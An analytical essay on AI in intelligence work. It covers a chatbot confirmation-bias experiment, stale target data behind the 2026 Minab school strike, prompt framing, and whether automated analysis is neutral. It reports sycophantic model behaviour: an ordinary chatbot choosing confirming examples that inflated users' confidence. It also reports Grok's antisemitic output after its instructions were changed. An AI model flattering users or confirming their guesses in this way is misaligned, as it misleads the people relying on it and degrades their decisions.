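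*E*[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

where *h* is a hypothesis, *d*₀ is what the person knew at the start and *d*₁ is the new example. The left side is the average belief in *h* after seeing the example, taken over all the hypotheses the person might have named. It equals the belief they started with, so a group of such people gets no closer to the truth. But each individual becomes more and more confident in whatever hypothesis they happened to name.

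Suppose six analysts suspect an attack and four suspect an exercise, and each is 60% sure. Each asks for reports that fit their own theory and receives three. All the reports are genuine, and each is twice as likely to turn up if that theory is true than if the other is. Analysts who treated these as a fair sample would now be about 92% sure. The group would still be split six to four and would have learned nothing about which theory is right.

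Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. A natural first guess is "even numbers that go up by two". A chatbot gave them further sequences, and they could revise their guess over three rounds. A sequence like 8-10-12 fits both the guess and the true rule, so it doesn't help the participant choose between them, whereas 14-2-40 fits only the true rule and shows that the guess is wrong.

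| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| As it liked, but with instructions to be enthusiastic and validating | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| As it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses, and raised their confidence about as much. Since the deliberately flattering version did no worse than the ordinary one, the choice of examples probably mattered more than praise. The results don't fit the theory perfectly, because the difference between confirming and contradicting people's guesses was not statistically significant. A five-minute puzzle is also much simpler than an intelligence question, and newer models may behave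 differently.

Users can themselves narrow the evidence through the search terms they choose. Batista and Griffiths describe research by Leung and Urminsky, who found that people often search for terms like "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would bring up both risks and benefits. People don't recognise this bias in their searches or correct for it. An analyst who searches for "launchers preparing to move" has the same problem, and a sycophantic model would make it worse.

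Officials who receive intelligence may face this risk too. AI platforms are beginning to let policymakers interact with intelligence themselves, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. A minister who asked such a platform for signs of an attack might have no analyst to point out that the question was one-sided.

### What analysts miss without software

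Automated selection is not as bad as this may make it sound, because analysts without software don't read everything either. Someone who read 200 randomly chosen reports out of the 10,000 would find about two of the 100 relevant ones, compared with the program's 80. An experienced analyst would choose much better, but would still leave most of the reports unread.

People have always made these selections for each other, as part of the delegation that Martin describes. *Lessons From the Watch Floor for the AI Era* (Marquita and Wiley, 2026) discusses how officers on the Pentagon's 24-hour watch floor reduce a constant stream of reports to the few a commander needs. A commander can't reject a report that a tired watch officer has already discarded, just as an analyst can't reject one that a program never displayed.

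Human selection is also biased. CSIS describes overworked analysts falling back on a small set of trusted, highly classified sources. It argues that software could show these analysts contrary reports they had missed or undervalued. In the launcher example, a program with good translation could have found the reports about the depot, which an analyst who doesn't speak the dialect might never have opened.

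The comparison should therefore be between two imperfect ways of selecting material, and the software will often process more of it. Its main disadvantage is that everyone who uses it can miss the same things. Ten watch officers will overlook different things, so a colleague may notice what one of them missed, but ten analysts using the same program may all miss the depot. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it removes the diversity of thought that lets people recognise what a shared model misses. They are writing about military command and do not measure the effect.

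MITRE (2021), a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, warned that AI search often has the same confirmation bias that analysts try to avoid. It suggested "widening the net" by using several algorithms to find evidence for alternative hypotheses. How well this works depends on whether the programs make different mistakes. If a second program also finds 80% of the relevant reports, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, the two together will miss about four of the 100. If both are weak in the same dialect and miss the same reports, they will still miss 20.

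Analysts can also use the same software to look for what they would otherwise overlook. A language model could search all 10,000 reports once for evidence of an attack, again for evidence of an exercise, and a third time for anything that fits neither. This gives analysts more control over the selection than they would have if they could only reject the results, but they have to know that an exercise is possible and have time to read what the model finds.

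## How people frame the data before a machine analyses it

A language model can find signs of a military exercise in 10,000 reports only if someone collected reports that would show one and stored them where the model can reach them. These decisions are part of framing, the human choices made before any analysis runs about what an agency asks, collects, names, labels and keeps up to date. Every analysis needs a frame, because nobody can collect everything or file it without categories. But a mistake in the frame affects every program and analyst that relies on it, and by the time they use it, the mistake usually looks like an established fact.

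### From a question to a database entry

In the launcher example, framing takes at least six steps:

1. The minister or an official sets the question. "Are launchers moving to the border?" leads to a search for launchers, whereas "What is the army doing this month?" might also turn up an exercise.
2. Collection managers choose the sources. Satellites over the main roads show vehicles but not the orders their drivers received.
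3. Database designers decide which categories exist. If they offer only "launcher", "other military vehicle" and "civilian vehicle", a plywood decoy has to go into one of the three.
4. An imagery specialist gives each item a label. One who is three-quarters sure that a shed holds missiles files it as "missile storage".
5. The specialist records the date and the doubt, or doesn't. If the form has no space for "three-quarters sure", the next reader sees only "missile storage".
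6. Managers and engineers decide which databases to connect. A colleague's note that the shed now holds fertiliser helps only if it appears next to the label.

A detection can be accurate and still mislead if its category is too coarse. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid near the Syrian village of Barisha, in which Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends, all farm labourers, were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the category "vehicle" doesn't separate fighters from farm workers, and someone had to make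 that judgement during the raid.

People lose the doubts and dates attached to a label even without software, but software lets the label spread further without them. A program that ranks sites by importance takes "missile storage" as an input, and it treats an entry from 2012 the same as one from this morning unless its developers made it use the date.

### Cooked data in a Swedish intelligence service

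Scholars have long objected to the phrase "raw data". *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*, a collection of essays edited by Lisa Gitelman, takes up Geoffrey Bowker's remark that data are always "cooked". Its introduction acknowledges that hardly anyone would disagree. Minna Räsänen and James Nyce applied the idea to intelligence in *The Raw is Cooked* (2013), a study of Sweden's Military Intelligence and Security Service (MUST). As the title suggests, what analysts receive as raw data already contains other people's choices.

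The fieldwork for the study ran from 2008 to 2010. The researchers interviewed staff, read documents and observed meetings, courses and field exercises, as Räsänen (2018) describes in *Collaboration and Research Practice in Intelligence*. They did not have free access to the service's premises, and Räsänen entered only occasionally, as a visitor. MUST chose the interviewees, who then corrected and approved the notes.

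Räsänen acknowledges the risk that the data reflected only certain viewpoints. The researchers' own data had gone through much the same process as an intelligence report. An organisation with an interest in the result had picked the sources, and the sources had a say in what went on record. Räsänen also found that the corrections served as quality control, so shaping data doesn't necessarily make them worse.

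Eriksson (2016), who studied the same service, argues that an implicit framework continuously influences the knowledge the service produces. The chapter *Practice for Creating Knowledge* describes how previously accepted knowledge and customers' needs direct part of the analytical work, while individual analysts make many of the choices about priorities and scope. This helps explain how an old label survives. If an agency has believed for ten years that a site is a naval base, its analysts will ask what the navy is doing there, so they are unlikely to discover that the navy has left.

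Both studies are qualitative and cover a single service before language models came into use. They are good evidence of how framing happens, but not of how often it leads to a serious mistake.

### The school in Minab

The best-documented recent case is the US strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school compound in quick succession. Between 170 and 264 students were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two US cruise missiles and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

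Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, and Just Security reports at least 165 deaths. The UN mission counted 157, including 123 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 26 November 2026) gives 156, including 120 children.

The school building had once been part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that the military's preliminary inquiry pointed to US responsibility. According to Human Rights Watch's (2026) summary of that report, officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). People involved in the internal review later told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according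 to EconoTimes.

Nobody has to make a mistake on the day a label is written for it to be wrong later. If a fraction *c* of sites changes use each year, the share of labels that are still right after *t* years is

(1 − *c*)^*t*

If 1% of sites changed use each year, a list of 1,000 sites that was never updated would contain about 68 wrong labels after seven years and about 182 after 20. The 1% rate is invented, and many changes would turn one kind of military site into another, but the ages are realistic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, which found that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. It also cites the New York Times as reporting that the imagery used for the Minab strike was seven years old.

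### The note and the warnings

According to the Los Angeles Times investigation, in 2019 an analyst flagged changes at the Minab site in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. When reporters asked about these flaws, DIA, which oversees MIDB and MARS, did not address them directly and instead described its analysts'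 work as thorough.

Senior officers also received more general warnings that the intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", but approved the strikes anyway, according to a CNN report of 7 July retold in Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*. Cohen's later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that the warnings were in critical databases. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders bypassed them for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. These sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has published nothing that confirms or refutes their account.

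The note was specific and correct, but even a commander with unlimited time could not have found it in the target database. The warnings reached commanders, if CNN is right, but presumably did not identify the school. A commander who approves 1,000 targets after such a warning can expect some of them to be wrong without knowing which. Approving them anyway is a choice to accept that risk, and the commander had the information and authority to choose differently.

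Linking the two databases would have solved only the first problem. It might have made the second worse by giving hurried commanders another set of notes to ignore. A stricter system could have automatically put every target with an old entry on hold until someone re-examined it, so that commanders would have had to decide openly to lift the hold.

The repeated reviews probably failed for the reason Eriksson's work suggests. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that in the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike, reviewers usually confirm that each target is legitimate. Satellite pictures of the Minab site showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who didn't compare them with older pictures would have had little reason to doubt the label.

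A more demanding but optional check, called target vetting, examines whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

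Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying profession that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. The shortage matters for framing because keeping a target list current takes years of dull work, most of which will never affect a strike.

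### Whether AI would have caught the error

In the first days after the strike, many critics blamed AI. Officials soon blamed people instead. They told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime. Albergotti, whose report for Semafor relies on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. The argument is roughly this:

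1. The wrong label was in a target list that people had compiled over decades.
2. Evidence against the label was available in satellite pictures and on public websites. Reuters found that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.
3. Software can compare far more pictures and pages than people can.
4. So AI could have prevented the strike, and the people who failed to use the evidence are to blame.

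The first two premises have good support, and the third is true. But the conclusion also requires someone to have set the software to make the comparison. Albergotti himself says reviewers would normally send a target to image-comparison software after noticing something odd. The check therefore depended on reviewers already having the doubt it was supposed to raise. Bloomberg's sources also said the school site was among those the Maven Smart System recommended for attack on the first day. If so, software handled the entry and passed the mistake on.

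Some targeting experts want every target routinely checked against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomalies. According to O'Connor, more than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours of the war. Carefully reviewing 1,000 targets for an hour each would take about 63 people two eight-hour days. If a program first picked out 100 suspicious targets, the same staff could spend ten hours on each in that time. If the program caught 80% of the 68 stale labels in the earlier example, about 14 would remain.

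Such a check would need protection against deception. A state could list its missile depots as schools if it learned that sites marked as schools on a public map are removed from American target lists. The program should therefore send the site to a person for review instead of deleting it automatically. That person would need recent imagery and enough time, both of which the reviewers seem to have lacked.

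Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official and critic of the campaign's speed, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the material behind each target, which makes meaningful human control harder to ensure. He added that a design flaw can easily cause outsized problems because software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the system cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. Albergotti also asks whether reviewers can keep up as AI compiles targets faster.

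Speed can't explain how the label came to be wrong, because the compound was a fixed site on a list that the military had maintained for years, and the analyst's note was nearly seven years old. Speed better explains why nobody corrected the label in the last days before the strike, since CNN's sources describe commanders in a rush. But people can rush without AI, and a commander who wanted 1,000 targets on the first day might have ignored the same warnings when working from a paper list.

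Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the Minab strike with two earlier US strikes. One hit a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The other, in 2021, killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after US forces misidentified them. The 2015 strike happened before Project Maven existed, so mistaken targeting on this scale doesn't require AI.

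Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, seems to give the best account of how the two explanations fit together. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties have often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which simply copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. In Minab, the false assumption was the label. If Maven used that label to recommend the site, the recommendation was no evidence that the label was right, and a commander who treated it as a second opinion would have counted the same old database entry twice.

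Better use of AI might have saved the school, but there is no good evidence yet that AI targeting reduces such mistakes overall. Shabibi, writing on 18 November, found no good evidence that Project Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Civilian deaths rose after the military introduced it, but the software may not have been the cause, because campaigns also differ in intensity and location.

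### What remains unknown

In Bloomberg's account, the most detailed public description of AI's part in the strike, Maven contributed to a human decision. Bloomberg does not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not based on any published findings. When reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role, the defence secretary's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

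Several facts would settle much of the dispute:

- whether any program compared recent pictures of the site with older ones;
- whether Maven showed the age of the data, or the warnings about it, next to its recommendation;
- whether Claude, the language model built into Maven, summarised any document about the site;
- how long anyone looked at this target before approving it.

The military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). In Cohen's account, American forces normally assess a strike in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged its intended target. Analysts finished these within a week, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, typically from DIA, go through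 all the relevant imagery and other intelligence.

These stages are also a form of framing. A missile that lands exactly on the coordinates of a school passes the test of whether it hit the intended target. Finding out why the school was a target at all requires a wider inquiry, and the third stage comes closest to that.

CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. One said leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of the previous year, when a DIA assessment contradicted the president's claim that strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. A US official said instead that an independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at once. Another source disputed this.

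The independent investigator submitted a first report in April, according to lawmakers, but Central Command has not released it. The official who defended the delay said the failures needed further examination because they went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Only a handful of officers are allowed to see what service members said in interviews, although CNN's sources thought this information could help commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. If the sources are right, people elsewhere in the military could still be using entries with the same faults.

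In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November. Trump has said he doesn't think there can be a conclusive report. He conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

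### Prompts as framing

With a language model, an analyst can do in one sentence some of the framing that used to take a department months. The prompt sets the question, and it often sets the categories and the sources too. Consider three requests about the same list of Iranian sites:

- "Rank these military facilities by importance."
- "Which of these sites may have changed use since their last review?"
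- "For each site, give the evidence that it is military, the date of that evidence and anything that contradicts it."

The first request presents every site on the list as military, so the model would simply rank a school with an old label, probably low. The second puts the label in doubt but works only if the model has recent material to compare. The third is for the date and the doubts that an ordinary database entry may have lost. A blank in the answer would also be useful, because it would show the analyst that nobody has checked.

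A prompt can also contain a quota. In DiNapoli's example, an analyst asks a platform for ten priority targets. If only six sites qualify, a model that follows the instruction will still produce ten, and the extra four may look as well supported as the rest.

Even a passing remark in a prompt can affect the assessment, because language models tend to agree with their users. Developers usually add standing instructions, which the model receives before the analyst's question. An instruction to "be concise and decisive" might improve most summaries but also lead the model to leave out the fact that the imagery is seven years old. An analyst who never sees that instruction can't tell whether a summary sounds confident because of the evidence or because of the instruction.

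Agencies can test for the effects of a question's wording more easily than for most other framing errors. An analyst can put the same question to a model in ten neutral wordings within minutes, whereas rerunning ten years of collection with different priorities would be difficult. If the model rates an attack likely in six answers and unlikely in four, the evidence does not settle the matter, and an analyst who had asked only once would have received a clear answer with no sign of the disagreement. Ten matching answers would be less informative, because they could all be based on the same wrong label.

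## Whether removing human judgement makes analysis neutral

People wrote the outdated label on the school in Minab, and people failed to correct it. Errors like that make it tempting to replace human judgement wherever software can do the work. The neutrality claim holds that analysis then becomes unbiased. At its strongest, the argument is this:

1. Analysts are biased and inconsistent. They tend to see what they expect, and they have careers and political opinions.
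2. A machine applies one rule to every case and has no career or party.
3. When a machine makes a judgement, no human judgement goes into it.
4. So the less people judge, the less biased the analysis, and analysis without human judgement is neutral.

### Who makes the claim

Hardly anyone publicly defends the full claim that removing human judgement makes analysis neutral. The plainest version is in a Liberty Nation News opinion column, *CIA Boasts an Intelligence Report Has Been Written by AI*, which predicts that political biases "would be removed" with AI-driven reporting. Even this column says AI should be a tool and not a substitute for human judgement.

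A Politico story reposted by Simple News Channel (2026) suggests that AI might change the fight over political slant in intelligence, though the CIA itself has not said so. President Trump and CIA director Ratcliffe have promised to root out an alleged left-wing tilt in the intelligence agencies, but deputy director Ellis did not explicitly address the issue in his April speech on AI, according to the story.

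Most writers claim only that AI can reduce bias. Marlin, in the US Army monograph *Using Artificial Intelligence to Minimize Information Overload and Cognitive Biases*, proposes AI as an aid to analysts who have more information than they can process. Cooper (2024), in *AI and Intelligence Analysis*, thinks that generative AI can help with cognitive biases but "not completely solve" them, and only if agencies clean its training data. Most objections to the neutrality claim don't refute this weaker claim, because a program with faults of its own can still catch some of an analyst's mistakes.

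### How biased analysts are

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, gave the standard account of analysts' mindsets in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts need mindsets, or expectations about how the world works, because without them nobody could tell which of forty intercepts mattered. But mindsets form quickly and are slow to change. Heuer describes an experiment in which people watched a blurred picture come into focus. The blurrier it was at the start, the clearer it had to become before they recognised it, because they had to give up the guess they had already formed.

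More information doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment Heuer describes, eight experienced horse-race handicappers predicted results using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information of their own choosing. Their accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence kept rising.

Cooper describes a mindset shared by a whole intelligence service. After Israel's victory in 1967, Israeli intelligence adopted what it called the "conception". This held that Egypt and Syria would attack only together, and only once they had missiles that could threaten Israeli airfields and civilians and a way to counter Israel's air force. Analysts interpreted new reports in light of the conception, and the two countries' attack in October 1973 took Israel by surprise.

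The best-known American intelligence failure is the October 2002 estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can and Can't Do for US Intelligence* suggests that today's AI could have helped overworked officers draw insights from far more data than they could read.

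A program might have avoided the wrong conclusion about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, but the intelligence files described a state that had built such weapons and hidden them from inspectors. Much of the reporting on mobile biological laboratories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account. A program that weighed those files accurately could have reached the same wrong conclusion sooner. It would have been more useful if someone had asked it what Iraq would look like if the weapons were gone.

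Analysts can forecast well, however. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts with what later happened. The analysts were good at telling events that would happen from events that would not. Their main fault was underconfidence, so they could often have stated their conclusions more firmly. The study covered one service and could count only forecasts clear enough to check.

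The usual remedy for bias is a structured technique, a fixed procedure that makes analysts set out their reasoning. In Heuer's own, the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list several explanations and test each item of evidence against all of them. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned this technique with colleagues who had not. The untrained group was slightly more accurate. Simple arithmetic worked much better, and the average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts.

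This supports part of the case for machines, since a mechanical step did what training had failed to do. But the step combined human judgements rather than replacing them.

### Political pressure

US law requires finished intelligence to be objective and "independent of political considerations" (McMahon, 2024). Republican and Democratic administrations have both faced accusations of breaking that standard. The Intercept (2024) describes a study by the research organisation RAND that quotes John Gentry, a former military intelligence analyst. Gentry said that during the Obama years, superiors told analysts to avoid terms that might trigger criticism of the administration's policy, and that analysts left out topics whose results might displease their superiors.

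Analysts have also been accused of slanting their work against a president. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, the intelligence agencies' watchdog reported in 2021 that some CIA analysts seemed to hold back their work on China because they opposed Trump's policies and did not want to support them.

Wiggins (2025) describes the current politicisation as having "little precedent". In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, fired the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council and the chair's deputy within days of the release of an assessment that undercut the administration's case on a Venezuelan gang. Her office accused them of "politicizing intelligence", according to Just Security. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings like these teach staff that "silence is the only job security". An annual CIA survey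 found that significantly more employees now worry about political influence on analysis, according to an *Atlantic* report quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026). The survey was voluntary, and the number of respondents is unclear.

In February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered 19 CIA reports retracted or substantially revised for bias, after reviews by a presidential advisory board and a team under Ellis, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Spy Shake-Up as CIA Yanks 17 Biased Reports After Probe* (2026). The CIA published redacted versions of three of them, on women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. Ratcliffe said they fell short of the agency's standards of impartiality. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, examined the report on extremism, found its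 analysis strong and called the retractions themselves a sign of politicisation.

Analysts can be biased, and they work under pressure. A program has the advantage of having no job to lose. But officials who want a particular answer can put pressure on the people who choose the program, write its standing instructions or decide which reports it reads. Those people are fewer than the analysts and harder for outsiders to see. An analyst who disagrees with an instruction can also refuse, write a dissent or complain to the ombudsman, so replacing the analysts removes some people who would resist pressure as well as some who might give in to it.

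### What "neutral" can mean

The step from "the machine follows one rule" to "the machine is unbiased" runs together several different properties:

- **Consistency:** the same evidence always gets the same answer.
- **Accuracy:** the answers match the facts.
- **Impartiality:** the answer doesn't depend on things that should make no difference, such as which country or party it would embarrass.
- **Freedom from values:** nobody's view of what matters, or of which mistakes are worse, affects the answer.

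A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is consistent and impartial but inaccurate. A launcher program could be right 95% of the time and still make nearly all its mistakes about one country, so it would be accurate overall but not impartial.

Consistency is still valuable, and it can outweigh a larger bias. For repeated estimates of one quantity, a standard measure of error, the average squared error, equals the square of the bias (how far off the estimates are on average) plus the square of their spread (standard deviation). Suppose the neighbouring state has 40 launchers. Analysts' estimates average 42 with a spread of 10, while a program always gives 46. The average squared error is 104 for the analysts and 36 for the program, so the program is more accurate by this measure even though its bias is larger.

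| Who makes the estimate | Bias | Spread | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 2 | 10 | 104 |
| The program | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| The average of ten independent analysts | 2 | about 3.2 | 14 |
| The average of ten analysts who share a mindset | 10 | about 3.2 | 110 |

The program does better than a single analyst, although its bias is three times as large, because the analyst's answers vary so much. Ten analysts who judge independently do better than the program, since their individual errors mostly cancel. If all ten share an assumption like the Israeli conception, averaging can't remove their common error, and the program does better again. Whether to prefer the program therefore depends on how large its bias is and how much the analysts think alike, which we can't infer from the fact that it follows a rule.

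Language models are less consistent than this program. The software that runs them usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Small changes in the question's wording can also change the answer.

A model also has no career to protect, but the company that makes it has customers and owners who may influence it. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic content and called itself "MechaHitler". The AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the company had caused this by changing the model's standing instructions, and that the episode "dispels the myth that frontier AI is somehow objective". One case doesn't show that most models have a slant, but it does show how easily someone can add one, and the next one may be harder to notice.

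Automated analysis can also reflect the reader's own opinions. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". A flattering human adviser also repeats a leader's assumptions, but most presidents know that advisers have ambitions and can take that into account.

### Where the judgement goes

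Automation moves judgement from the person handling the case to people who made general choices earlier, often before the case arose. These people chose the question and the threshold, and decided how to label ambiguous images, such as an unclear shape under a tarpaulin. For a language model, people at the developer also decided which answers to reward in training.

Moving judgement from analysts to the engineers who set the rules can be an improvement. An engineer who sets a rule months in advance doesn't know which answer the minister will want, while an analyst who decides at the time does. The engineer can also write the rule down for others to examine. Courts and tax offices use general rules for much the same reasons.

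But an early choice affects every case, and the people who made it may never learn what effects it had. The reader of a machine-generated report also has nobody to ask why the program counts the shape under the tarpaulin. The third step of the neutrality argument is therefore false as it stands, because the analysis still depends on human judgement, which may have become better or worse.

### Why every threshold involves a value judgement

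Some of these choices can't be settled by facts alone, however good the data. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), and philosophers now call it the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. In outline:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
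3. So scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.
6. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compares a drug that may contain a lethal dose of poison with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. It would be reckless to require only as much evidence for the drug's safety as for the buckles' soundness.

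For a program that flags items, the argument gives an exact rule. Let *p* be the probability that an image tile shows a launcher, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the program flags the tile, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it doesn't flag the tile, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Flagging is the better choice when

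(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *F* < *p* × (*F* + *M*), and so

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold depends only on how the two costs compare:

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Flag when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| One-ninth as high | 90% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as high | 10% |
| 99 times as high | 1% |

The same rule also shows how a given threshold weighs false alarms against misses. Setting it at 90% treats a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss. That could suit a system whose flags lead to strikes, but hardly one meant to warn a city of an attack. Leaving the software at 50% isn't neutral either, because it treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

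The formula works only if the program's scores are true probabilities and each kind of mistake always does the same amount of harm. The second assumption is only roughly true. With a threshold of 1%, about 99 of every 100 tiles that only just pass are false alarms, and after a week of those the analysts may stop looking. In practice, an agency may just flag the 200 tiles a day that its staff have time to check, which hides the value judgement in the staffing budget.

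The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Under this arrangement, the program would report 85%, and the minister, who answers to voters, would decide whether that was enough. Analysts try to do the same with words like "probably". This works well when there are few items, but a minister can't review 10,000 probabilities, so someone more junior has to choose which ones to pass on.

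Values can also affect the probability itself. Heather Douglas showed how in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours. How a pathologist should classify a borderline slide depends on whether it is worse to overstate the danger or to understate it. People who label training pictures have the same problem. If their manager tells them to mark every doubtful shape as a launcher, the program will learn to give doubtful shapes higher scores, and the number that reaches the minister will already reflect the manager's view of which mistake is worse.

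Analysis can depend on values without being a matter of political taste. Douglas holds that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. An analysis can also be impartial about values, for instance by using a threshold that both parties accept and applying it to every country. But the argument implies that any threshold involves values, even if the analyst is removed.

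### What governments mean by unbiased AI

The US government has tried to make neutrality a condition of its contracts. Trump's July 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

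An analyst would have little objection to the demand for truth, which resembles the agencies' own standards. The order's best example also involves a clear factual error: an image model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. The neutrality principle is harder to apply. The order names one ideology, associated with the president's opponents, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its concepts. Suppose an analyst asks whether discrimination against a minority is causing unrest in the neighbouring state. If the evidence shows that it is, truth-seeking requires a clear yes. But the company that supplies the model may prefer a vaguer answer, because it must pay the costs of removing the model if an agency cancels the contract for non-compliance.

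The ban also has two large gaps. It covers only slant that developers "intentionally encode", not slant that a model picks up from its training text. It also allows ideological judgements that the user asked for or can readily see, and a company can meet this requirement by disclosing the model's standing instructions or other documents. In that respect the order is closer to a disclosure rule than to a guarantee of neutrality. Disclosure is probably more useful for intelligence work, because an analyst can allow for a slant they know about.

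Most of this is optional for intelligence agencies. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which puts the order into practice, does not apply to national security systems, but it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. It requires agencies to ask the seller for at least its usage policy, summaries of the model's training and testing, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may request further items if they think they need them, including the results of bias tests that use, for example, pairs of prompts on political topics.

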